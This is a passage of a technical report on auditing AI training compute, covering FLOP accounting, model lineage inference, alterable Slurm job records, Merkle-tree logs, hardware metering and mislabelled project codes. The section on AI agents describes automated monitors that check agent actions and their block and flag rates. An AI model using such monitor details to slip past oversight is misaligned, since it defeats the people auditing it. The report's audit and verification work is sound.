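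Suppose the auditor had found only M8's pretraining run. That run is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP short of the threshold, and making up the difference would take about 450,000 H100-hours at 100% utilisation and the 16-bit peak. Unexplained jobs totalling less than that could not have taken M8 over the threshold, unless they used 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the limit. The continued pretraining run took 2.21 million hours, so even without the checkpoint link the auditor would have known that a large amount of compute was unexplained.

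### Operations executed and operations counted

The chips may have performed many more operations than the European rules count, because the rules exclude recomputation done to save memory. In the forward pass, a network processes a batch of data and produces results called activations. It needs them again in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. To save memory, programs can discard activations after the forward pass and recalculate them when they are needed.

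If the forward pass takes F operations, the backward pass takes about 2F, so a training step needs about 3F. Discarding every activation adds a second forward pass, so the chips execute about 4F, a third more than the step needs.

There are accordingly two measures of utilisation, which *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) sets out. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) includes only the operations that one forward and one backward pass require. Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) also includes recomputation. With the paper's own method, which recomputes only selected activations, the difference is small:

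HFU / MFU ≈ 1 + s / 6h

Here s is the number of tokens in a training sequence and h is the width of the model's internal vectors. For a model with one trillion parameters, MFU was 56.3% and HFU was 57.0%.

A European count needs MFU. A training program can calculate it without any reading from the chip, using the formula in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026):

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token / peak FLOP per second

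The result is only as accurate as the operations-per-token figure. Beam's developers, for instance, used 6 × active parameters and left out part of the attention calculation, a part they estimated at about 2% of the total. On-chip counter readings don't depend on such a formula, but they generally include recomputation.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training job whose program reported a utilisation of 26%, while an estimate from the chip's counters gave 34%. The investigators found that the program's formula left out recomputation, and adding it raised the reported figure to 33%. This correction made sense because they wanted to know how hard the chips were working. For a European count, the original 26% was the right figure, and using 34% would have overstated the compute by about 31%.

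This kind of mistake would reverse the finding on M8. If both utilisation figures came from chip counters and the program recomputed every activation, the auditor should multiply the total by three-quarters, which gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. California's and New York's definitions don't mention recomputation, so an auditor working under several laws would do well to report both totals.

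### Recording the links as jobs run

Much of the work of tracing a model's lineage would be unnecessary if the training platform recorded what each job read and wrote. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this. A developer uploads a dataset, a base model and settings, and the platform runs the training in its own container. The platform then hashes the inputs and outputs, lists them in an "AI bill of materials" with details of the software environment, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

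An auditor could link two jobs by comparing their records. If the output hash in one record matches the base-model hash in the other, the second job started from the model the first one produced. AIBoMGen doesn't yet link records this way, but its developers list automatic lineage chains as future work.

They tested the prototype on one computer with an Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer graphics chip. Training took 13 to 231 seconds, depending on the number of passes through the data, while producing the record took about 0.4 seconds each time. The records were also small compared with the models and datasets. These results are a poor guide to the overhead for a frontier model, because hashing time grows with file size. Hashing a two-terabyte checkpoint at one gigabyte per second would take over half an hour, although many machines could share the work.

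The prototype doesn't let users run their own code, because code running on the training machine could falsify the record. Large developers would probably resist this restriction. Users can run only approved workflows, which so far cover classification and regression with TensorFlow on images and tables. An attacker who broke out of the container or obtained the signing key could still defeat the prototype's security. Vandendriessche and colleagues also describe AICert, which uses a security chip to tie together the settings, dataset hashes and output weights. AICert supports only fine-tuning, inside one predefined container.

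Model signing interferes less with the developer's work. The developer hashes a finished model's files and signs a statement listing the hashes, for example with Sigstore, the open-source signing framework that *Sentry* (2025) builds on. A valid signature shows that the key holder vouched for exactly those files, but not which job wrote them.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signing claims about the training as well, such as the datasets, code version, start and end times, and a checksum of the training logs. These claims include the type of chip but not the number of chips or the scheduler's job number. Adding the job number would be a small change that would let an auditor go straight from a signed checkpoint to its job record. The claims would still come from the developer, and signing them would make them harder to disown but wouldn't verify them.

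Signing every intermediate checkpoint could take a lot of computation. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), current methods must remeasure a whole model even when fine-tuning has changed only some of its weights.

### Inferring descent from the weights

If nobody recorded whether two checkpoints are related, an auditor may still be able to tell from their weights. Thakur and Khoury do this for checkpoints of the same architecture. Within each block, they multiply the matrices that carry data in and out, subtract a component that independently trained networks also have, and compare what remains across the two checkpoints. Related checkpoints score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

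In a test on 45 pairs of small language models, the score separated every descendant from every independent or distilled model. It also correctly identified which three of ten public models were descendants of Meta's LLaMA-2. With M8, such a test could confirm that the released weights came from the pretraining checkpoint even if a conversion had changed the hash. But the score is the same whichever checkpoint comes first, so it can't show which one is the parent.

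Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, infer the direction by adding a third checkpoint from the same family. If each checkpoint is a point in space, two models fine-tuned separately from one parent usually lie in almost unrelated directions from it. Seen from one of the children, the parent and the other child lie in roughly the same direction. The researchers measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is near 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones:

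cosine at the parent = ρ

cosine at the child = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

Here ρ is the cosine between the two children's updates, and λ is the length of this child's update divided by the other's. If the updates are equally long and at right angles, the cosine is 0 at the parent and 0.71 at the child, so the checkpoint with the lower value is the likely parent. The rule fails when ρ is greater than λ/2. If this child's update were a tenth as long as the other's, a ρ just over 0.05 would make the rule pick the wrong checkpoint, so short fine-tuning runs may be hard to place in the lineage.

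Li and colleagues tested 176 checkpoints from 16 families and identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child decisions. They also correctly ordered all five test chains of successive fine-tuning runs. Their method was less accurate at telling parent-child pairs from siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. For the public models, the answers used for scoring came from the publishers' declarations on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A developer's own sequence of checkpoints would be a better test, because the true order is known.

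Merged models need a different calculation. In most merges, each weight is roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights at the same position:

merged weight ≈ sum over parents of (proportion × parent's weight)

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) uses samples of the weights to estimate each parent's proportion in a merged model, requiring the proportions to add up to one. For one public merge, the estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions. An auditor could use this method to find an undeclared parent, but only if that parent's weights were among the candidates. In a test of ordinary descent, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates, and it produced no false positives in 107 unrelated pairs. These results are good, but the test was small and was run by the tool's creators.

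A statistical match between two models can also start a dispute about their lineage without settling it. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's, and Bin Adil and Aamir recount that no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis. An auditor with access to Huawei's job records could have looked for a job that loaded the Qwen weights.

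If a developer won't show the weights to the auditor, the auditor can use the probabilities that the model assigns to chosen texts as weaker evidence of its lineage. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's descendants tend to inherit the increase. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, used this to rebuild 25 family trees of seven or nine models each. Their method identified the right parent 74% of the time when they had the actual training examples, compared with 17% or less by chance. It assumes that the auditor knows every fine-tuning task and has access to every intermediate model, and it doesn't handle merges.

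Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because a student model trained from random weights inherits none of its teacher's weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models' outputs instead, using 250 forward passes per model, and treats the similarities as hypotheses to check with more specific tests. If a released model's outputs closely resembled those of another of the developer's models, the auditor would have a reason to search the job records for a run that generated the released model's training data.

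## Whether job records can be altered, and how alteration is detected

The developer's own administrators normally run the SQL database that holds Slurm's job records, and anyone with the right password can change any row in it. Slurm's tools also let people edit parts of a record after the job has finished. Most edits are probably innocent, but an auditor who estimates compute by multiplying GPUs by hours needs to know whether either number has changed since Slurm first recorded it.

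### What people can change after a job ends

Users can change the comment and the "derived exit code" on their own jobs, according to SchedMD's manual for *sacctmgr*, Slurm's account-management tool. The derived exit code reflects the user's judgement of whether the job succeeded. A job's WCKey can also be edited, which can move its GPU-hours to a different project. None of these edits changes the number of GPU-hours.

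The manual also describes changing the resources in a completed job's record, which can include the number of GPUs. It warns that the change is permanent and that "the original value will be lost afterwards". However, the manual's list of "the only fields" that can be edited after a job completes does not include resources.

That list is probably incomplete. In Slurm's *as mysql job*, the source file that handles job records in the database, the editing function has code for replacing the resource figures. It allows an edit only if the person owns the job or has at least operator status. Only operators can change administrators' comments, but the function has no such check for resource figures. Another part of Slurm may have one, so an auditor who wants to know who could have changed a GPU count should ask for a test on a throwaway job.

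Other errors need direct changes to the database. At the University of Utah, a single quotation mark in a reservation's name stopped slurmctld from communicating with slurmdbd. Richardson (2016), in *Cleaning up errors in slurmdbd*, told SchedMD that the records of the many jobs run during the fault showed zero nodes and zero processor cores. The node lists were still accurate, so staff could work out the right numbers. SchedMD replied that the staff would have to correct the records by hand, and that this shouldn't affect anything else in the database. An auditor at such a site would find signs of direct editing in records that the edits had made more accurate.

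Slurm's repair tool can make a record less accurate. If slurmdbd never receives notice that a job has ended, the job becomes a "runaway". To fix it, the tool sets the end time to the latest of the job's start, eligible and submission times. For a job that ran, that is normally the start time, so the recorded duration becomes zero. If this happened to the invented job 481207, the 319,488 GPU-hours of its last run would disappear from the database, and Slurm would by default mark the job "completed". An auditor should list every large job with a duration of zero and look for its output file.

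### What the transaction list shows

slurmdbd keeps a list of transactions, meaning administrative changes, which an auditor can filter by date, type of change or the person responsible. SchedMD describes the list as covering changes to "clusters, resources, accounts, associations, etc." In this manual a "resource" is usually a software licence that several clusters share, so the description doesn't settle whether the list includes edits to job records.

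Slurm's transaction list probably records edits to jobs. When someone edits a job, the editing function passes the time, the person's user name, the record's identifier and the new values to what appears to be a general routine for recording changes. But the source file that reads the list, *as mysql txn*, has no separate field for the old value. An auditor might therefore learn that an administrator set a job's GPU count to 1,024 on 3 June without learning that it had been 2,048. Editing a test job and then reading the list would show what the developer's version of Slurm keeps.

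A change made directly in the database bypasses slurmdbd, so it leaves no entry in the list. The database's own binary log, which servers use to copy changes to one another, may have recorded it. By default, recent versions of MySQL keep this log for 30 days, while MariaDB keeps it only if an administrator turns it on.

Slurm has the same defaults for deleting and archiving transactions as for job records. Sites can collect better evidence in advance by having slurmdbd log more of its activity. SchedMD describes one setting that logs the network address, user and type of every request slurmdbd receives, and another that logs the database statements it issues about jobs. By default, slurmdbd sends its messages to the system log, which a site can forward to a machine the cluster administrators don't control.

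After someone changes a job's GPU count, Slurm schedules a recalculation of its usage totals from the job's start date. The totals should soon match the edited record, so comparing the two is unlikely to reveal the change. When someone changes a job's WCKey, Slurm's code appears to move the user's whole total for the chosen period from the old key to the new one, even if only one job changed. A mismatch between a project's jobs and its total may therefore be a side effect of an honest correction.

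An auditor can look for alterations by comparing the live database with copies made before any edit, such as old backups, monthly reports to the finance department, or the optional second record that slurmctld writes when a job finishes. At Utah, Richardson traced faulty records from gaps in the graphs of a separate reporting tool.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Comparing copies of job records can reveal alteration only if an unaltered copy survives. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider check a long history against one short string. Slurm's manuals describe no such log, so a developer would have to build one from the information Slurm produces.

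People add entries to such a log but never edit them. Slurm updates a job's row when the job ends, so the log would need separate entries for a job's start, each requeue or resize, its end, and any later correction. Utah's corrections would have been new entries, with the faulty originals still in place.

The simplest design is a hash chain. The software hashes each new entry together with the result of the previous hash:

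link n = hash(link n−1, entry n)

Each link depends on every entry before it, so changing an old entry changes all the later links. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest link can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches their copy.

A chain alone doesn't stop an intruder from rewriting the entries and recalculating every link. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed this in the late 1990s with keys that change after each entry. The logging machine starts with a secret key, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to calculate a tag, which nobody without the key can forge. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

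tag n = MAC(key n, link n)

key n+1 = hash(key n)

MAC stands for message authentication code, the standard method for making such tags. Each key is a hash of the previous one, and hashing can't be reversed, so an intruder who steals today's key can't recover yesterday's key or forge yesterday's tags. This property is called forward security. The trusted machine can recalculate every key from the first one and check all the tags.

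Forward-secure logging offers much less protection against a dishonest developer than against an intruder. It assumes that the logging machine was trustworthy until an intruder broke in, but a developer could have kept the first key or written false entries with valid tags. Forward-secure keys would help a developer show that no outsider or rogue employee had rewritten old records, but only if someone else had set up the machine or the developer could prove that it had erased the keys.

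Hash chains are also slow to check. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach (2009) calculated that proving the presence of one entry in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with an ordinary hash chain, but about 3 kilobytes with their tree-based log. Their log uses a Merkle tree, in which the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, is left.

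A Merkle tree allows two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log with a given root. A consistency proof shows that today's log is an earlier log, unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has used both since 2013. Its logs are far larger than any scheduler's database, so the number of jobs on a cluster should not be an obstacle.

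### Four job records and one changed GPU count

A toy hash that can be worked out by hand shows how the tree exposes a change. Each job's hash is the job number plus 7 times the number of GPUs plus 13 times the number of hours, keeping only the last three digits of the total. Two hashes are combined by adding 3 times the left one to 7 times the right one and again keeping the last three digits. Anyone could find two inputs that give the same toy hash, but nobody knows how to do that for a real hash such as SHA-256, which is 256 bits long.

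Suppose an administrator changes the GPU count for job 102 from 2,048 to 1,024:

| | GPUs | Hours | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 101 | 256 | 50 | 543 | 543 |
| Job 102 | 2,048, later 1,024 | 156 | 466 | 298 |
| Job 103 | 64 | 25 | 876 | 876 |
| Job 104 | 512 | 45 | 273 | 273 |
| Jobs 101 and 102 combined | | | 891 | 715 |
| Jobs 103 and 104 combined | | | 539 | 539 |
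| Root | | | 446 | 918 |

The original records come to 356,928 GPU-hours and the altered ones to 197,184. An auditor who kept the original root, 446, can tell that the records have changed. An auditor who also kept the other old hashes can compare them with the new ones down the tree and trace the change to the first pair and then to job 102. A hash can't be turned back into the original GPU count, so the auditor needs a backup or another source to recover it.

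To prove that job 102 is in the original log, the developer supplies its record and two hashes, 543 for job 101 and 539 for the second pair. The auditor hashes the record to get 466, combines that with 543 to get 891, and combines 891 with 539 to get 446. The number of hashes needed grows slowly with the size of the log. For a log with one entry for each of the 4 million jobs in Meta's reliability study, a proof would need 22 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 704 bytes.

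Suppose four more jobs then finish, and their combined hash is 260. The new root is the last three digits of 3 × 446 + 7 × 260, which is 158. For a consistency proof, the developer supplies 260, and the auditor combines it with 446, which is already on file. If someone had altered job 102 in the meantime, the new root would be 574. With a real hash function, the developer would have no practical way to find a value that linked 446 to 574.

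Crosby and Wallach also proposed storing a summary at each point in the tree and including it in the hash. If the summary is a sum of GPU-hours, the first pair in this example has 332,288, the second has 24,640, and the root has the total. An auditor could follow the large sums down to the large jobs without reading every small one, and could check that each sum equals the two below it added together. This would suit training compute well because a few large jobs usually account for most of it.

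### Why an outsider has to hold the root

If only the developer has the root, nobody else can use the tree to detect a change, because the person who changed job 102 can recalculate the hashes and present 918 as the original root. The developer therefore has to give the root to somebody it doesn't control, such as a regulator, an auditor or a public timestamping service, before it has a reason to change anything. The recipient records when the root arrived, which also prevents the developer from backdating entries.

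Someone could alter an entry undetected only until the developer lodges the next root, so daily roots would allow up to a day for changes. For a pretraining run that lasts 60 days, the first day's root would cover the entry for the job's start. The developer couldn't drop the job without leaving evidence after seeing at the end of the run that the model had crossed a threshold. It would have had to omit the job on the first day, when the run's total compute was still uncertain.

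The root of a well-designed log reveals no project names or chip counts. The software should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, because job records are fairly predictable. Without that number, someone who saw a job's hash in an inclusion proof could try likely combinations of GPU counts and hours until one produced the same hash.

A developer could still show one log to the regulator and another to its auditor, each with valid proofs. The regulator and auditor would discover this if they compared roots for the same day. Certificate Transparency has the same problem and relies on independent parties who watch the logs and can compare what they receive.

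A lodged root can reveal only changes made after it was lodged. A developer that starts lodging roots in 2027 can hash its entire database, including jobs from 2025, but this won't show whether anyone changed the 2025 records in 2026.

Even a tamper-evident log doesn't show that an entry was true when the developer wrote it. If an engineer entered a training run under an evaluation project, the log will preserve the false label. An inclusion proof also doesn't show that the developer entered every job. An omitted job has no hash and leaves no gap in the tree, so the auditor has to look for missing jobs another way.

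### The completeness test

The auditor can compare the jobs with the hours the chips had available. Over any period:

chips × hours = job time + idle time + reserved time + downtime

Slurm's `as_mysql_rollup`, the source file that calculates usage totals, keeps separate figures for time allocated to jobs, idle time, planned downtime and unplanned downtime. If software calculates idle time as whatever is left over, the time from a missing job is counted as idle and the totals still balance, so an auditor should do more than check that Slurm's totals balance.

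The auditor therefore needs an independent figure for as many terms as possible. For example, a cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million GPU-hours available in 30 days. Suppose the evidence gives these amounts:

| | GPU-hours | Where independent evidence might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5.9 million | Program output and backups |
| Idle time | 0.6 million | Readings from the chips |
| Reserved time | 0.1 million | Readings from the chips |
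| Downtime | 0.3 million | Repair tickets and suppliers' records |
| Unexplained | 0.3 million | None |

At 100% utilisation and the 16-bit peak, the unexplained hours could have produced at most 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninth of the European threshold. As with M8, the auditor can leave the gap unresolved if the model's compute is below the threshold by more than this amount. If the auditor also has no independent evidence for idle time, reserved time or downtime, the uncertain total rises to 1.3 million hours, or 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over three such months, the unverified hours could hide enough compute to cross the threshold.

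Checking each node is better than checking the cluster as a whole, because errors can cancel out in the totals. The auditor can use the node lists in the job records to draw a timeline for every node, counting only the part of each job that falls within the audited period. Two jobs that each had exclusive use of a node can't overlap on it, and every gap between jobs should match an idle period or a recorded fault.

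Comparing the GPU count with the node list would expose the change to job 102 even without a tamper-evident log. With eight GPUs per node, a job that held 2,048 GPUs should list 256 nodes, but the altered record shows only 1,024 GPUs. If someone had also shortened the node list, 128 nodes would appear to have sat idle for 156 hours. Readings from the chips could contradict that, as could the program's output, which often includes the number of GPUs it started on.

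Auditors should check downtime records separately. Slurm's node events record when an outage started and ended, the reason for it, and often who took the node out of service. SchedMD notes that the events leave out transitory states such as "draining", in which a node finishes its current job but accepts no new ones. If staff take only some of a node's GPUs out of service and the site doesn't track GPUs, Slurm may record no event, and those GPUs will look idle. A reason such as "replacing faulty GPU" should match a repair ticket. If 200 nodes were "down for maintenance" for three weeks with no tickets, the auditor should ask for power and network readings from those nodes.

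#### What the test can't see

The test covers only the machines on the auditor's list. Slurm's node count comes from the developer's configuration, so it won't include a rented cluster, a Kubernetes installation or a rack that staff have removed from Slurm. Slurm's cluster events list the nodes it managed at different times, which can reveal machines that were later removed. The auditor can compare these lists with invoices, leases and insurance schedules. Inspectors can also count the machines on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes this as possible with current methods but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring.

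Someone with direct access to a node may be able to start a program without going through the scheduler. Slurm will then record the node as idle while its chips are working. An auditor can't detect this from the job records alone and needs evidence from the chips, the power supply, the network or the files that the program wrote.

### Who should hold the evidence

#### The developer

The best reason to leave the records with the developer is that it can explain them better than anyone else. It has the checkpoints, the program output and the experiment tracker, and its staff know what a job name like "m7-pre-b" means. It can also keep trade secrets on its own premises and deposit only hash roots elsewhere.

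The developer also has a reason to report a low figure. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that self-reporting may become less reliable as the incentives to obscure results grow. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' figures without setting up an independent technical way to check them. Fines for misleading answers help only if someone else has evidence that can contradict the developer.

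Developers can already supply job records. Adding a tamper-evident log would be a modest software project, since the methods are old and other industries use them. Agreeing on which events to log and who receives the root hashes would be harder. A law could require both the records and the log without deciding in advance which jobs count towards a model.

#### The cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that cloud companies could act as record keepers and verifiers, much as banks keep records for money-laundering investigations. They already collect much of the information this would require, to bill customers and run their services. According to Ansari, this information includes chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and network traffic. The developer can't edit these records. Billing also gives the developer and the cloud provider opposing interests, because a customer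 will dispute an inflated bill and a provider will notice unpaid use.

However, a developer that rents 10,000 GPUs for a year typically pays for all of them whether they are busy or idle, so the invoice confirms the cluster's capacity but not which jobs it ran. *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges that even the more detailed technical data can't show which dataset a job used or whether it ran a particular evaluation, unless the provider has access to the customer's code and data.

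The more serious objection is that some developers have no independent provider. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and other developers have close partnerships with the companies that supply their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* would apply the same duties to a provider inside an AI company, so that the company couldn't avoid them by calling its use internal. That would produce a second set of records, but the same company would control both. A developer could also divide its work between several providers, none of which would see the total.

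Of the three options, provider records are the most readily available source of evidence from outside the developer. Ansari classes them as "currently deployable" and also lists a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to count a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the customer approached a threshold, without needing to see its data or code. The legal basis is weaker than the technical one. *Governing Through the Cloud* used as its case study a US executive order that imposed reporting duties on providers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

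An auditor can use both the provider's and the developer's records. The provider's figures are best for the left side of the completeness test, the chips and hours available, and the developer's records show how those hours were divided between jobs. A developer that understated its jobs would then have to account for the missing hours as idle time or downtime.

#### Chips that sign their own measurements

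A chip could count its own operations and sign the total with a secret key built into the hardware. The scheduler's administrators couldn't alter the total without invalidating the signature, and the auditor would not have to assume a utilisation. If each chip reported a running total instead of separate amounts, a missing report would be easy to spot, and the next report would include the missing operations.

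Ansari compares three designs:

- Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, so adapting them would cost least. They are also the easiest to attack, because firmware can reach them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.
- James Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. They have no single protective enclosure, so an attacker could reach them physically.
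- FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, is a proposal by Petrie and colleagues for a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. It would watch all the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip, count operations without counting any twice, and destroy its secret keys if someone broke in.

FlexHEG has the strongest security case, but Ansari points out that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic goes through a second processor. FlexHEG's designers say they are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

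A signed count of operations also wouldn't show which model they were used for. It would probably include recomputation, which the European rules exclude, and it would count a chip's inference work along with its training. Yonadav Shavit has proposed connecting chips to models by having each chip's firmware regularly save a snapshot of the weights and store a hash of it. Inspectors would then examine the logs from a random sample of chips. If 2,048 of a cluster's 10,000 chips had been used for an undeclared run, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the logs are intact and the inspectors know about all 10,000 chips.

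None of these designs is available for an audit today. Ansari says on-chip metering and FlexHEG require research and development, and cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centres. If work had begun in 2026, signed measurements would have become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Existing chips have some of the parts, including keys that Nvidia builds in at manufacture and a way to confirm which firmware is running. But Ansari reports that the H100's protected mode had not supported jobs across several GPUs, so it could not be used for large training runs.

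Ansari also argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors work to a lower standard, under which tampering is likely to leave evidence. If measurements of training compute were held to this standard, a broken enclosure or a chip that stopped reporting would prompt an inspection, and the auditor would treat the affected chip's hours as unexplained until the developer accounted for them.

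## How easily project codes are mislabelled, and what exposes it

A project code can be wrong even if nobody has edited the record since the job ran. A person or a default setting sets the code before the job starts, and the scheduler cannot check it against what the program later does.

### Who chooses each label

In Slurm, administrators create the accounts and decide which users may charge jobs to them. They can also configure Slurm to refuse a job if the user doesn't belong to the account or has no access to the WCKey. These settings don't check whether the account or WCKey describes the job correctly, so an engineer who belongs to both a "pretraining" account and an "evaluation" account can charge a pretraining run to either.

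Kubernetes labels are free text unless an administrator restricts them. An admission policy, a rule that the API server applies before it stores an object, can reject a Job that has no project label or whose label isn't on an approved list. This catches misspelt project names, but it doesn't catch a Job labelled with the approved name of a different project.

| Label | Who chooses it | What the software can check |
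|---|---|---|
| Slurm account | The user, or a default that an administrator set | Whether the user belongs to the account |
| Slurm WCKey | The user, or a default | Whether the user has access to the key |
| Slurm job name and comment | The user | Nothing about purpose |
| Kubernetes namespace | Whoever submits the job | Whether that identity may create jobs there |
| Kubernetes label | Whoever wrote the job's definition or its template | Whether the value is on an approved list, if a policy exists |

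Permissions still give an auditor some evidence. If only three people could charge jobs to an account, the auditor knows whom to ask. But a user who belongs to just one account will charge everything to it, so the auditor can learn that person's team from the account but little about any particular job. The auditor needs the membership lists from the time of the job, because people change teams. Slurm normally keeps removed accounts and associations in its database, flagged as deleted, which helps with older jobs.

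### Honest mistakes and deliberate misbooking

Default accounts probably cause many of the honest errors. Slurm requires every user to have one. If an engineer moves between model teams in June but keeps the old default until September, every job submitted in the meantime without an explicit account is recorded under the wrong model. An administrator can also change the default for a whole group of users with a single command, so a sudden jump in an account's usage may not reflect a change in the work.

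Shared service accounts cause a similar problem. Many teams have an automated pipeline, with its own login and project code, that evaluates each new checkpoint. If an engineer adds a fine-tuning step to the pipeline, the fine-tuning jobs inherit the evaluation project code.

Some labels are right when the engineer types them and become wrong later. A team might label a run as an experiment, then decide they like the results and continue it until it becomes the released model. Nobody has a reason to correct the first month's records.

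Other jobs fit more than one category. A program that generates answers, scores them and saves the best for training does both evaluation and data generation. Safety work is just as hard to separate. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute for its AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety, and called the estimate conservative. Casper and colleagues' wider count exempts work done only to reduce risks, so the total would depend on where a developer draws the line between safety and other work.

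People also misbook jobs on purpose, and not always to mislead a regulator. A team may have used up its own budget, or another project may have higher priority in the queue. The error in the model's compute total is the same whatever the motive, but the auditor will draw different conclusions about the developer.

The pattern of errors can help separate these causes. Careless errors should go both ways, with some training booked as evaluation and some evaluation booked as training. If nearly all the large errors lower one model's compute total, or if they begin as that total nears a threshold, the auditor has reason to suspect intent. A bad default can also push every error in one direction, so the auditor should rule that out first.

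### Jobs submitted by AI agents

A job record may now name a person who had little to do with the job. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* takes this figure from a post Anthropic published in September.

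Press accounts of the post don't mention what appears in the submitter field when an agent starts a job, so the next two sentences are inference. If the agents share a service account, the field identifies the platform but no individual. If each agent uses its supervisor's login, the field names an engineer who may never have seen the job. Either way, the agent may have copied the project code from a template or an earlier command, and it could repeat a wrong code across hundreds of jobs.

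Agents may also leave better evidence of purpose than engineers do. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that an automated monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect, and a second system analyses the agents' activity afterwards. If Anthropic stores each transcript (the record of an agent's instructions and actions) with the job number, an auditor could read why the agent started the job. This link is also an inference.

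The monitors would probably not catch a wrong project code, because Anthropic designed them to find threats and harmful patterns of behaviour. The first monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions Anthropic analysed for August. The second flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. An auditor would instead have to start from the largest jobs and look up the transcripts behind them.

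### What researchers found when they compared labels with programs

No published study appears to measure how often AI developers' project codes are wrong. The closest evidence comes from scientific supercomputers, where researchers have compared the names users gave their jobs with the programs those jobs ran.

#### Recording the program

*XALT* (McLay, Fahey and Budiardja, 2017) describes a tool that takes a census of the programs on a cluster. When a user builds a program, XALT adds code that runs just before and just after the program. According to XALT's documentation, this code records the running time, the number of parallel tasks and the shared libraries the program loaded. Users don't have to do anything, so the record doesn't depend on the job name they typed.

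XALT doesn't record every program. The first version tracked only programs that used MPI, a standard way for parallel processes to exchange messages. According to a session description from the ISC High Performance conference, more than a third of computing cycles went to work that didn't use MPI. The second version removed this restriction, but McLay and colleagues say it records only the first task of each job. If a job runs several different programs at once, XALT misses the others. Sites also filter out programs by location and machine to keep the amount of data manageable.

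On an AI cluster, XALT would often record the program as Python, since engineers commonly use Python to start both training and evaluation. The list of libraries might show that the job used GPUs and communicated between nodes, but it wouldn't show whether the job updated any weights.

#### Classifying jobs from performance data

A program's use of memory, processors and storage can also identify it. Gallo, White and colleagues tested this in *Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques*, using 1,683,850 jobs that ran for more than a minute in 2014 on Stampede, a supercomputer in Texas. XDMoD is a system for analysing job records, and SUPReMM adds performance measurements to it.

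The researchers first tried to identify each job from the path and name of its program, using a list of 121 well-known applications:

| Result | Jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a known application | 969,641 | 57.6% |
| Had a program name that matched nothing, such as "main" or "data" | 238,929 | 14.2% |
| Had no program information | 475,280 | 28.2% |

They then trained a classifier on 100,000 identified jobs and tested it on another 100,000, covering 20 applications. It classified 97% of the test jobs correctly. Five measurements, mostly of memory and processor use, were enough to reach 90%.

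The classifier did far worse on jobs with no known name, which are the ones an auditor would most want to identify. When the researchers required a probability of about 80% before accepting an answer, it could classify only around 20% or less of these jobs, so at least a third of all jobs on Stampede remained unidentified. Gallo and colleagues explain that many of these ran custom programs unlike anything in the training data. Grouping applications into 12 broad types hardly helped. Python jobs were the hardest of those types to recognise in the test data, with 66% classified correctly, though there were only about 2,000 of them.

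In *Taxonomist*, Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) designed a classifier that can label a program "unknown". They collected 721 measurements per second from every node of Volta, a 52-node supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories, and trained the classifier on 11 scientific benchmark programs. They tested it on cryptocurrency miners, a password cracker and 58,366 ordinary jobs that 28 users ran over six months. The classifier's F-score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was above 95%.

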